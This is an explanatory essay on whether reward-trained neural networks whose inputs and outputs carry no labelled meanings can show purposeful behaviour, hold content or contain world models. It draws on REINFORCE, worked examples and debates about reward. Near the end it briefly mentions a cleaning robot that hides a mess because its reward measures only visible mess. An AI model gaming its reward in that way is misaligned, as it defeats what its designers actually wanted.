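# Whether a neural network that maps inputs to outputs without labelled meanings can produce meaningful interactions

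## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Engineers use such functions to play games, steer robots and hold conversations, and people who interact with them readily describe them as having aims and beliefs. But the numbers in a network aren't labelled with what they stand for. The question is what in the network, if anything, corresponds to those aims and beliefs.

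*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a training task that illustrates the difficulty. The task, Key Minigrid, is a maze on a square grid with a key and a locked door. At each step the network receives numbers that encode the 5×5 block of squares in front of a marker, and one more number for whether the marker carries the key. It then produces one of four outputs. The game's code names these "move forward", "turn left", "turn right" and "use", but for the network they are four positions in a list. If the marker reaches the goal square, the game returns a score that depends on the number of steps taken. Picking up the key and unlocking the door earn no score.

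After successful training, the marker heads for the key, then the door, then the goal. An onlooker would say that it is looking for the key. *From Actions to Words* (2025) includes a similar description, written by a language model, of a trained agent in a similar task whose "primary goal is to locate and use a key". The same summary later gives a plainer account that fits the same moves, in which the agent turns towards the nearest key or door by following a simple rule of reducing distance.

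### From numbers to an action

A network consists of many small units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number by which the value passing through it is multiplied. A unit adds up these weighted values and applies a rule to the sum, and the result is the unit's activation. If a unit receives the values 3 and 1 through connections with weights 0.5 and −2, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A common rule turns negative sums into 0, so the activation would be 0. Activations change with every input, whereas weights ordinarily change only in training.

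Researchers call the part that chooses actions the agent, and everything it acts on the environment. In a game-playing network the last units yield one number per action, and a standard formula converts these into probabilities: 0.9 for "turn left", say, with the rest shared among the other three. The rule that leads from what the agent has observed to these probabilities is its policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

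$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

which means that the agent draws its action $a_t$ at time $t$ from the probabilities that the policy $\pi$ assigns, given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far and the task $g$. With only one task, $g$ drops out. Where a network computes the policy, the weights hold it.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines reward as a single number that the environment returns at each time step to indicate how well the agent is doing. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total of these numbers. Haas points out in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, that in machine learning the researcher designs the reward to convey what the agent should achieve. A person also decided which number encodes a key and that reaching the goal square gives a reward. Human meaning is therefore present all around the network, but it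 can reach the network only as numbers.

### Answers, predictions and scores

Reward is only one of the signals that can change weights. In supervised learning, a person supplies the correct output for every training input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, mention the familiar case of handwritten digits, in which a network takes 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28×28 image, and produces ten, one for each digit. When the image shows a 7, training increases the output that people have assigned to 7. Even here, the word "seven" never enters the network, because the label is supplied only as the position of the correct output.

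Training by prediction, or self-supervised learning, takes the right answer from the data. A language model receives a stretch of text and is trained to give a high probability to the text that follows it in the data. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the language model as the example of this method and the classifier as the example of supervised learning.

Reward-only training provides no right answers. If the Key Minigrid agent turns left and never reaches the goal, no signal shows whether the left turn was the mistake or which output would have been better. The agent's actions also determine which inputs it receives next, so changing the policy changes the data it learns from.

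### What "without labelled meanings" can mean

A label is a name or a correct answer that a person attaches to something. A network can have labels in one place but not in another.

In DoorKey, a close relative of the opening task, *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) encodes each square of a 7×7 view as three numbers, for object type, colour and state, which gives 147 input numbers in all. If the code for a key is 5, the designer could change it to 9 before training and the network would learn the task just as well, though perhaps at a different speed. The paper also gives rules for the task that keep the names, including one that recommends picking up a key if it matches the colour of a door and the agent is carrying nothing. Anyone who knows English can read a plan from that rule, which nobody could do with the 147 numbers.

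People rely heavily on such cues. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a platform game in which the player must take a key to a door. Each version had 120 players, who were told neither the goal nor the reward. Players of the original finished in 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all went to the key before the door. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, the average rose to 4.3 minutes and only 42 of the 120 reached the key first. When every visual cue about objects was hidden, the average rose to about 20 minutes.

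That game was too large for the learning agents of the time, so the comparison with a machine comes from a simpler game with no key. New textures raised the time people needed from just under one minute to two, while a reward-trained agent took about four million actions with either set of textures. The agent had no prior knowledge that the new textures could disrupt. One agent on one small game is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect of a learner that never recognised a picture of a key as depicting a key.

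The units inside a network have no names either, however the network is trained. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 example in which Alec Radford and two co-workers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. They had not trained the network to form such a unit, and they chose the name "sentiment neuron" after finding it. They also carried out an intervention, a deliberate change to internal activity. When they fixed the unit's value at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. Later work questioned how much the unit matters for prediction, but the results were unclear. To read a feature from many units at once, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations.

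Finally, the correct answer can be missing. A game-playing agent trained by reward alone has no correct answers to learn from and no names for its inputs, outputs and internal units. A language model is a mixed case. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a number, so in a narrow sense the model's inputs have no names, but people already use those tokens as words, and their order reflects that use. Zhu notes that the training text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. The model also has many correct answers to learn from. Zhu gives the usual training sequence as next-token prediction on internet-scale text, then fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material), then reinforcement learning. A score replaces the correct next token only when reinforcement learning begins.

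A language model given a maze, by contrast, can be told what the symbols mean. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) supplies a legend in words: K is a key and can unlock doors, D is a locked door, and the agent has to pick up the key before it can open the door. The four moves are called UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT. The Key Minigrid agent has to learn the equivalent from its scores. Its success is therefore no evidence about words, and we can infer little from a language model's success in the lettered maze about what a network can learn from unnamed numbers through reward.

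### What "meaningful" can mean

Behaviour is meaningful to people when they can make sense of it and respond to it. Someone who watches the marker in the maze can predict its next turn or help by moving the key closer. Meaning of this kind depends only on the behaviour and its audience, and it is enough for much of what people want from machines.

A state of the network itself has content if it is about something, so that it can be accurate or mistaken. Philosophers disagree about what would give a state this property. Grounding is the connection between a symbol or state and the things in the world it concerns. In research on networks, a representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that the network uses to produce its output. Part of the philosophers' disagreement is whether having representations is enough for having content. In *Language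 Models as World Models*, a recorded talk, Andreas asks whether networks trained to generate text represent the meaning of that text, and maybe even the world it describes.

Whether the system has experience is a separate question. A system has experience if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like for a person to taste coffee.

Behaviour can be meaningful to people even without content or experience. Suppose the maze in Key Minigrid never changed. A fixed list of moves would then fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal every time, and someone watching a single run would again say "it is looking for the key". But the list doesn't vary with the key's location, so nothing in it could be right or wrong about the key. Hardly anyone would say that a list of moves has experience.

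Real networks can become more like that list. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) trained agents in a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 6, a key near one end and a door at the other. The input is two numbers, the agent's position and a 0 or 1 for whether it holds the key. The actions are 0 for left and 1 for right. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and loses 0.01 for every step. Training always starts at position 2, so a good agent goes left for the key and then right to the door. At position 2 it needs the key number, because it passes there both before and after picking up the key. From position 3 onwards it can ignore that number, because on its usual route it never gets that far without the key. Even a policy that picks the better action only half the time holds the key on 83.2 per cent of its visits to position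 6, and one that picks it nine times in ten holds the key on 99.9 per cent of them.

Suau then started the agents at position 6 without the key. Agents trained on Q-values, which rate an action by the total reward expected after it, did poorly. Those trained on advantages, which subtract the average value of the situation from that total, coped well. Suau also found that the Q-value agents' action probabilities depended much less on whether they had the key.

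An agent with a state that means "I hold the key" and an agent with only a habit of going right from position 6 look the same on the usual route, because both fetch the key and carry it to the door. If an agent pushes right at position 6 with empty hands, either its "I hold the key" state is false, or it has no such state and the onlooker has read the key into its behaviour. Suau's comparison favours the habit for the Q-value agents. He used environments built to expose this fault and draws no conclusion about more complex ones, so the experiment establishes that the gap occurs but not how common it is. It also doesn't show whether the agents have experiences, since nobody has proposed a way to determine that from a corridor run.

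### What "world model" means

Arguments about content often turn into arguments about whether a network contains a "world model". *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition of the term. People apply it even to video generators that produce realistic footage but do not model actions. The survey suggests calling those "generative world simulators" and reserving "predictive world models" for systems that forecast future states from actions.

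Andreas proposed a scale that sorts models by the questions they can be used to answer. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* explains it using the solar system. A look-up table holds memorised answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow, and a simulator can compute what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

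Li and colleagues settle for something close to the map. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network keeps track of where the robot is on a floor plan. For them, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read a simplified picture of the world's current state from its activations. To rule out trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function can read the same picture directly from the input or the output. A separate test is whether the picture affects what the network does. The condition on inputs matters in the opening case. In Key Minigrid, the agent's input includes a number for whether it carries the key, so if a probe finds this fact inside the network, the fact need not have been created by training. Good performance doesn't establish that a network has a world model either, since, as Li and colleagues remark, a look-up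 table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask for prediction. Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. A world model is then any approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error stays within a bound:

$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

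In Key Minigrid, let $s$ be "facing the locked door with the key", $a$ the output "use", and $s'$ "the door is open". The true probability of $s'$ given $s$ and $a$ is 1, and it falls to 0 if the agent has no key. A network that encodes both probabilities to within, say, 0.05 has a world model of that part of the game. A network could instead encode that the agent has the key and is facing the door, but nothing about what "use" would do. It would then have a record of the current state but no world model in the predictive sense.

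From here on, "world model" has its predictive sense and means internal information sufficient to predict what follows from an action. A record of the current state will be called a record, not a world model. Designers call an agent model-free when they give it no explicit component for predicting the results of actions and train its policy directly by trial and error. The term describes what they built, but training may still have put the same information into the policy's weights, without labels showing where it is.

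## How reward ties unnamed inputs to useful outputs

Before training, the Key Minigrid agent is about as likely to turn in circles as to pick up the key. Training then changes its weights by a short formula that uses only the input, the action the agent took and the reward that followed, and has no term for keys or doors.

### The learning rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of such formulas under the name REINFORCE. They are the ancestors of what researchers now call policy-gradient methods. Suppose the network receives input $x$, takes action $a$ and gets reward $r$. Each weight $w$ then changes by

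$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a \mid x)}{\partial w}$$

The last factor is a gradient, which measures how fast the logarithm of the action's probability would rise if the weight rose slightly. It is positive if raising the weight makes the action more likely and negative if it makes the action less likely, and the computer can calculate it from the network alone. Using the logarithm divides the gradient of the probability by the probability itself. Rare actions therefore produce larger changes, which makes up for how seldom the agent takes them.

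The middle factor compares the reward with a baseline $b$, such as the average of recent rewards. A reward above the baseline makes the action more likely for that input, and a reward below it makes the action less likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as supervised learning in which the "labels" are the agent's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out. The comparison is apt, but nobody has checked these labels the way a person checked the digit classifier's.

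The formula also has no term for how the environment turned the action into a reward. The agent can learn by running the policy and recording the score, without a description of walls or locks. Williams remarked that "non-model-based" might describe his algorithms better than "simple".

A few lines of algebra show why the rule works. Take a fixed input, and let $r(a)$ be the reward for action $a$. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, the change in a weight (leaving out $\alpha$) is

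$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,(r(a)-b)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a)}{\partial w} = \sum_a (r(a)-b)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$$

The baseline disappears in the last step because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This leaves the gradient of the expected reward. Williams proved that in a network whose units all receive the same reward, the average update also points in a direction that increases expected reward. Any single update can still make the policy worse. A method that only moves toward higher expected reward can also stop at a mediocre policy that no small change improves.

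### A worked example

Imagine a small vehicle with two inputs. Input 1 has the value 1 when there is food on the left and 0 otherwise, and input 2 does the same for food on the right. There are two outputs, A and B. Output A drives the motor that turns the vehicle left, and output B drives the one that turns it right. One weight runs from each input to each output, which makes four, and all four start at zero. Each output adds up its weighted inputs, and the sums $s_A$ and $s_B$ determine the probabilities:

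$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

The reward is 1 for turning towards the food and 0 for turning away. The learning rate is 1 and the baseline 0.5.

Food appears on the left. Both sums are 0, so each output has a probability of 0.50. Suppose the vehicle takes A, turns left and receives a reward of 1, which is 0.5 above the baseline. With this formula for the probabilities, the gradient for the weight leading to the chosen output is 1 minus that output's probability, here 0.5. For the weight leading to the other output, the gradient is the negative of that output's probability, here −0.5. The weight from input 1 to A therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the weight from input 1 to B falls by 0.25. When food next appears on the left, the sums differ by 0.5, and the probability of turning left is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62.

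Suppose instead that the vehicle takes B. It turns right and receives a reward of 0, which is 0.5 below the baseline. The gradient is 0.5 for the weight to B and −0.5 for the weight to A. Multiplying by −0.5 lowers the weight to B by 0.25 and raises the weight to A by 0.25. The successful left turn produced the same changes, so the probability of turning left is again 0.62. The weights from input 2 don't change, because input 2 is 0.

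On a second trial with food on the left, a correct turn raises the probability to about 0.71. A wrong turn raises it more, to about 0.75, because the wrong turn is now the less likely action and so has the larger gradient.

With a baseline of 0 in this example, a correct first turn would move each weight by 0.5 and a wrong one would change nothing. The average change would still be 0.25, but the change in any particular vehicle would depend on whether its first turn happened to be correct. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that, in general, a baseline that does not depend on the action does not change the average update and can greatly reduce how much individual updates vary around it.

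### Swapping the motor wires

Someone now crosses the wires so that A turns the vehicle right and B turns it left. They reset the weights to zero and train again. When food appears on the left and the vehicle takes A, it turns right and receives a reward of 0, so A becomes less likely. If it takes B, it turns left and receives a reward of 1, so B becomes more likely. After one trial with each input, the two vehicles compare as follows.

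| | Original wires | Crossed wires |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from input 1 (food left) to A | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Weight from input 1 (food left) to B | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Weight from input 2 (food right) to A | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Weight from input 2 (food right) to B | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability of turning towards the food | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The second vehicle's weights are the reverse of the first's, but the two behave the same way. If an engineer had labelled output A "left" in the code and forgotten to change the label after crossing the wires, the second vehicle would have learned just as well, because the learning didn't use labels. It depended on how each output actually moved the vehicle, which affected the network only through the reward.

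If the wires were crossed without resetting the weights, the once-trained vehicle would turn towards the food with a probability of only 0.38. One more trial with the same input would raise that to 0.53 or 0.47, depending on which way it turned. So the same four weights make a vehicle that tends to approach food with one wiring and avoid it with the other, and nobody could tell which from the weights alone. Any connection between output A and "left" depends on the network, its wires and its surroundings together, and a theory of content will have to account for that.

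### Rewards that come late

The vehicle receives its reward immediately after each turn. The Key Minigrid agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, so its training needs a way to give it credit for picking up the key and opening the door earlier.

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, Williams's method adds up the gradients from every step and multiplies the total by $r - b$. A pointless turn early in a successful run therefore gets the same factor as the move that fetched the key. Over many runs this mostly evens out, because pointless turns also occur in failed runs, while every successful run includes fetching the key. But the updates from individual runs are noisy, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* gives this as the reason the method often learns slowly.

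One improvement is to credit an action only with what came after it. The usual quantity is the return, the sum of later rewards with more distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return.

Predicting the return brings a larger improvement. A value function assigns to each situation the total reward the agent can expect from there under its current policy. Haas uses coffee to illustrate the difference between reward and value. Drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high value because it leads to the coffee.

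The agent can learn these values without waiting for the end of the episode. Haas takes an example from Richard Sutton in which a forecaster predicts on Monday a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, then on Tuesday predicts 60 per cent. Temporal-difference learning lowers Monday's prediction towards Tuesday's at once, without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday, because Tuesday's prediction was made closer to the event.

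Suppose that in the maze, the value of standing next to the key is 0.5 and the value of holding it is 0.8. Picking up the key brings no reward but, ignoring discounting, raises the value by 0.3. The learning rule can use that rise in place of $r - b$, so the agent still becomes more likely to pick up the key. Murphy gives the more general form, which uses the value of the situation as the baseline and so multiplies the gradient by the advantage.

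A value function contains much less information than a world model. It can assign a value of 0.8 to having the key without representing what the action "use" does to a door.

None of this helps if the agent never receives a reward. Williams's networks explore because they choose actions at random, using probabilities set by the policy, so they occasionally try unlikely actions. In a long task that may not be enough. If exactly one sequence of ten moves led to the goal, an agent choosing at random among four outputs would find it about once in a million runs. Until then, with no reward and a baseline of 0, the rule would change nothing. Researchers therefore often add a reward that the agent generates for itself. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including rewards for reaching surprising situations and for getting better at predicting the environment.

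### Working out what unnamed signals concern

The vehicle would have learned just as well if input 1 had signalled a lamp instead of food, provided that turning towards the lamp earned the reward. It learned how to respond to its inputs, which leaves open whether a system could also find out what its inputs signal from the inputs alone.

*Action-Based Autonomous Grounding* (Choe, 2011) presents this as a puzzle. A green disc appears in one of four places on a black screen. Nobody could guess from the screen that the discs stand for brain cells, each of which responds to lines of a different orientation. Someone who could see both the discs and the lines would work it out quickly. Choe points out that a brain is in the position of someone who sees only the screen, because it receives the spikes (the electrical pulses of its cells) and cannot separately observe what caused them.

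His answer is movement, which he illustrates with an agent that he built with two colleagues and first reported in 2007. The agent looks at a small patch of an image through a set of orientation sensors. Its policy receives only the sensors' responses and chooses a direction in which to move the gaze. The reward is the dot product of the responses before and after the move, which is large when the same sensors respond strongly both times. For example, if the second of four sensors responds to a diagonal line, the responses might be (0, 1, 0, 0). Moving the gaze along the line leaves the responses unchanged, so the reward is 1. If the gaze instead moves onto a horizontal edge and the responses become (1, 0, 0, 0), the reward is 0.

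The agent learned to move in the direction that matched the active sensor, such as diagonally for the diagonal sensor. Choe reports that its table of sensor states and movements came close to the ideal one, both with four sensors on artificial images and with eight on natural ones. The diagonal movement runs at 45 degrees, as does the line that activated the sensor. In Choe's view, this gives the agent the meaning of its own signal in the form of an action. He claims that a system can solve the problem only through self-initiated action, not through perception alone.

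The experiment shows that action can be enough, but the claim that passive perception can never be enough rests on the puzzle, which uses only four still pictures. In a long recording of such signals, some sensors would tend to respond one after another as lines curved past, and a passive learner could infer from this which orientations were neighbours. It would still have trouble telling the pattern from its mirror image, in which each orientation has the same neighbours, so Choe may be right that there is something a passive learner cannot work out.

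The agent's movements are also unnamed. Training linked sensor 2 to movement 2, which inside the agent are only positions in two lists. We call both "diagonal" because we can see the image. A defender of Choe can reply that movement 2 carries the gaze along the line whatever anyone calls it, and the crossed wires support that reply, since the physical effect determined the outcome there too. But Choe had to choose the reward for unchanging responses, build the orientation sensors, and limit the agent's choices to movements. If the agent had been able to keep its gaze still, it could have collected the reward without learning anything about lines.

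Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, had gone further with less built-in knowledge. Their program controlled a robot without being told what its sensors measured or what its motor signals did. It relied on very general facts about robots, such as that a small change in a motor signal nearly always has a small effect on the sensors. It used the effects of its motor signals to work out a new set of controls, one for each way the robot could move. It then generated candidate features from the sensor readings and tested which were useful, for example for following a path. It then reduced its controls to a finite set of actions that took the robot from one distinct state to another, and a map can be built from these states and actions.

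This took place in a simulation, with a ring of distance sensors as the main input. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later wrote in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* that the 1997 work had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem and that they were working towards physical robots. The work is still a useful contrast to the vehicle, because the robot's program learned how its signals were related from the effects of its own movements, before anyone gave it a rewarded task.

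In both systems, each signal always arrives at the same input. In 2021 Yujin Tang and David Ha removed this last cue to what a signal means. Their agent consists of identical small networks, each of which receives one input and the agent's previous actions, and a further step that combines their results regardless of order. When Tang and Ha shuffled the inputs in the middle of a run, the agent recovered without the new weights that the vehicle with crossed wires had needed. It could do so because each small network used the recent values of its signal to identify what kind of signal it was receiving. The networks acquired this ability through training on a score.

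### Purposeful-looking play from a score

The vehicle has four weights, and nobody would be tempted to credit it with a plan. The impression of purpose grows with the task.

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published a network that learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It learned Q-values instead of adjusting a policy directly, but the score was its only indication of what to do. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues say that such agents acquired aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control, depending on what each game required. They infer this from the agents' behaviour, but the Q-value agents in Suau's corridor show that an agent can perform well in familiar situations having learned very little.

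AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is the main example in *Reward is enough*. In Go, its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. The same method produced different skills in chess. Besides the reward, AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game, which it used to search ahead.

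In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated figures to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward when they were all out of sight, and the seekers when they had a hider in view. Neither team earned reward for touching the boxes and ramps in the playing area. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach before the search began. This behaviour is hard to describe without language of purpose, such as "so that". Each new strategy changed which actions earned reward for the other side, and that change was enough for the learning rule to produce the next strategy.

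Researchers have since applied the method outside games. Silver and colleagues mention robot arms rewarded only for successful grips, which learned to separate an object from its neighbours and to grasp again after a poor hold. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the field from the Atari work to drones that support communication networks and language models trained on human feedback or trained to reason through problems. Determining whether such systems plan internally requires experiments on their activations, not just descriptions of their behaviour.

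*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) applies the rule from the vehicle to search agents, which look up information before they answer a question. Training compares five attempts at the same question, using the other attempts as the benchmark for each one. If all five answers get the same score, no attempt beats the benchmark, and the scores give no basis for adjusting the weights. The paper therefore adds a bonus for progress in retrieving useful material, which can separate attempts whose answers scored alike.

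### Is reward enough?

Silver and colleagues drew a much bolder conclusion from results like these. They hypothesise that perception, language and the other abilities we count as intelligence all serve to collect as much reward as possible. A simple reward in a rich environment would then produce abilities that nobody rewarded directly. They distinguish this from the uninteresting claim that one can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. A squirrel that has to keep hunger down needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. An agent rewarded with +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, use tools or persuade people to help.

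On this view, the choice of reward matters rather little, because the environment makes perception and memory necessary whether the agent is rewarded for avoiding hunger, surviving or collecting pebbles. "Reward is Enough" also conjectures that a sufficiently powerful agent learning by trial and error in such an environment would develop these abilities. The paper offers no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and it accepts that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

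Critics replied that the hypothesis offers little to test. Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that it is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that its supporters mostly repeat that observed solutions are consistent with it. Lecture slides from McGill University present the paper more charitably, as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could serve as a single formulation of the problem. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation can explain knowledge, language or social intelligence, and treats the idea as a revival of older doctrines such as behaviourism, which explained behaviour by its history of reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison, and say that their agents can construct and use internal state, which behaviourism left out. That is a fair answer, and it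 makes the interesting question what happens inside the agent, which their paper deliberately doesn't examine.

The most detailed reply accepts that agents maximise reward but disputes that a single numerical reward is enough. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligent agents have to balance several objectives and should receive a separate reward for each. They still think that maximising a single reward can account for knowledge, learning and imitation, and can even lead agents to develop a language, though not to use it in all the ways people do.

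Their mathematical point concerns weighted sums, the usual way of merging objectives. Suppose three courses of action score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on safety and speed. Whatever share of the total weight goes to safety, one of the two extreme options scores at least 0.5, while the balanced option always scores 0.4. An agent that maximises the weighted sum will therefore never choose the balanced option, even if its owner wants it to. A single number also cannot express a strict order of priority, in which no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety.

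*Beyond Outcome Rewards* calculates the reward by adding 0.25 times retrieval progress to the answer's score, with both measured from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always gets more reward than a worthless one, but a better answer can still get less than a worse one. For example, an answer that scores 0.8 with no retrieval progress gets 0.80, while one that scores 0.6 with full progress gets 0.85.

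The argument is stronger against weighted sums than against single-number rewards in general. A designer could reward what the vehicle's owner really prefers, for example by using the lower of the two scores at the end of each run as the reward, and the balanced option would then win. Vamplew and colleagues have a better case when priorities change. The merged number doesn't show how much of it came from safety, so an agent that has only ever received that number has no basis for adapting when safety starts to count for more. An agent that receives separate rewards can learn about both all along.

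They also appeal to biology. An animal must respond to pain at once but can put off hunger for hours, and the value of food compared with water depends on whether it is hungry or thirsty. A single reward could vary with the animal's condition in the same way, so these examples don't settle the matter. Their remaining objection is that relying on a single reward would be unwise even if it worked. They compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI consumes everything else to make paperclips, and they find it worrying that Silver and colleagues present the collector as good news.

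This dispute settles less about unnamed numbers than readers might expect from the papers' titles. A list of five rewards is as free of labels as a single reward, and the learning rule would use it in much the same way. Both sides accept that scores can produce useful behaviour. Neither has shown how far the resulting abilities go, because the evidence comes from games, which are, as Silver and colleagues say, far narrower than the environments of animals.

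### How much the designer supplies

An obvious objection to all these examples is that a person decided food was worth 1, built a sensor for food on the left, connected the motors and chose the number of outputs. Perhaps the meaning was there from the start, and training only copied it into the weights.

Training added only the vehicle's choice of turn for each input. Each of the two inputs can go with either of the two turns, so there are four ways to behave consistently. The designer's choices left all four open, and experience picked one. The designer could easily have written down the right pairing, but didn't have to know it. If the engineer had crossed the wires by accident, the pairing they wrote down would have been wrong, but the vehicle would still have learned the right one.

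In larger tasks, the reward specifies less of the behaviour. AlphaZero's reward of +1 for a win at Go contained no opening sequences, yet it found some that human players had not. Nobody had told the hiders what a ramp was good for. The complaint is strongest where the reward checks every step, as it nearly does for the vehicle, and weakens as the reward covers only a distant result that the agent can reach in ways the designer never thought of. The environment supplies much of what the reward leaves out. Designers build simulated environments too, but they can include a climbable ramp without deciding that an agent should climb it.

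Even when an agent computes its own reward, as with curiosity and similar rewards, a person has chosen what it computes. Zhou and colleagues argue that such rewards remain tied to the particular environment, and they propose rewarding an agent for its ability to reshape its own store of knowledge in controlled ways. Someone still has to choose that measure, as Choe did when he rewarded unchanging responses.

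Animals are the hardest case for the complaint. Haas discusses what two researchers, Juechems and Summerfield, call the paradox of reward. Animals receive no score from outside, so the taste of an apple arrives through the senses like everything else, and the animal itself has to turn it into a reward. One explanation is that animals evolved mechanisms for doing so. If that is right, animals didn't choose their basic rewards either, yet people who believe that a hungry squirrel's states are about nuts don't usually change their minds when they learn that hunger evolved. An inherited reward therefore can't be enough to rule out meaning. The comparison is limited, because a squirrel that finds no nuts dies, while a network that scores 0 only has its weights changed. Theories of content differ on whether this difference matters.

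Failures also count against the complaint that training copies the designer's meaning into the weights. Zhou and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of clearing it up, because its reward depends on how much mess is in view. If training had copied what the designer meant by "clean", the robot would have cleared up the mess, but it learned what the reward measured instead.

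## Why success at many goals requires information about the environment

The learning rule that trained the vehicle contains no description of the environment, but a successful agent might still learn one. Richens and colleagues cite Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps observing and reacting doesn't need an internal one. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had published what they considered a proof that an internal model is necessary.

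### The good regulator theorem

The proof comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (1970). A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always takes the same action when the system is in a given state.

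To prove this, suppose the best regulator sometimes responded to the same state with two actions that led to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wasn't the best. All its actions in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss, which leaves a table with one action per state.

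Conant and Ashby called this table a model of the system. They concluded that successful regulators, including the brain, have to make models. But the blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that a table that maps states to actions is called a policy in reinforcement learning, and describes the result as almost trivial.

The table can even contain the same action in every row. If a cold store's cooling unit, at full power, brings the temperature down to 2°C in any weather, a regulator that always runs the unit at full power gets the same outcome every time. It satisfies the theorem with no information about the weather. The outcome doesn't have to be desirable either. The post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, on the online forum LessWrong, mentions a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C) and still counts as good.

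John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. The proof shows that the best regulator without needless randomness is equivalent to one that first determines the system's state and then chooses an action, but this doesn't imply that the regulator determines the state internally.

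A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that an ordinary thermostat senses the temperature of the room, not the weather. It turns the heating on when the room gets too cold. It would work just as well with a heater twice as powerful, so it needs no information about the heater's power. Brooks's view works well for a device like this, which has one goal and constant feedback.

### Agents that accept many goals

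Richens and colleagues consider a more demanding kind of success. Their agent is goal-conditioned, meaning that its policy takes both a goal and the history of events as inputs. The same agent can therefore receive different goals in the same situation.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which specifies states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. The goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals, so "get the key, open the door, reach the exit" has a depth of 3. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, it can let a maintenance robot either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

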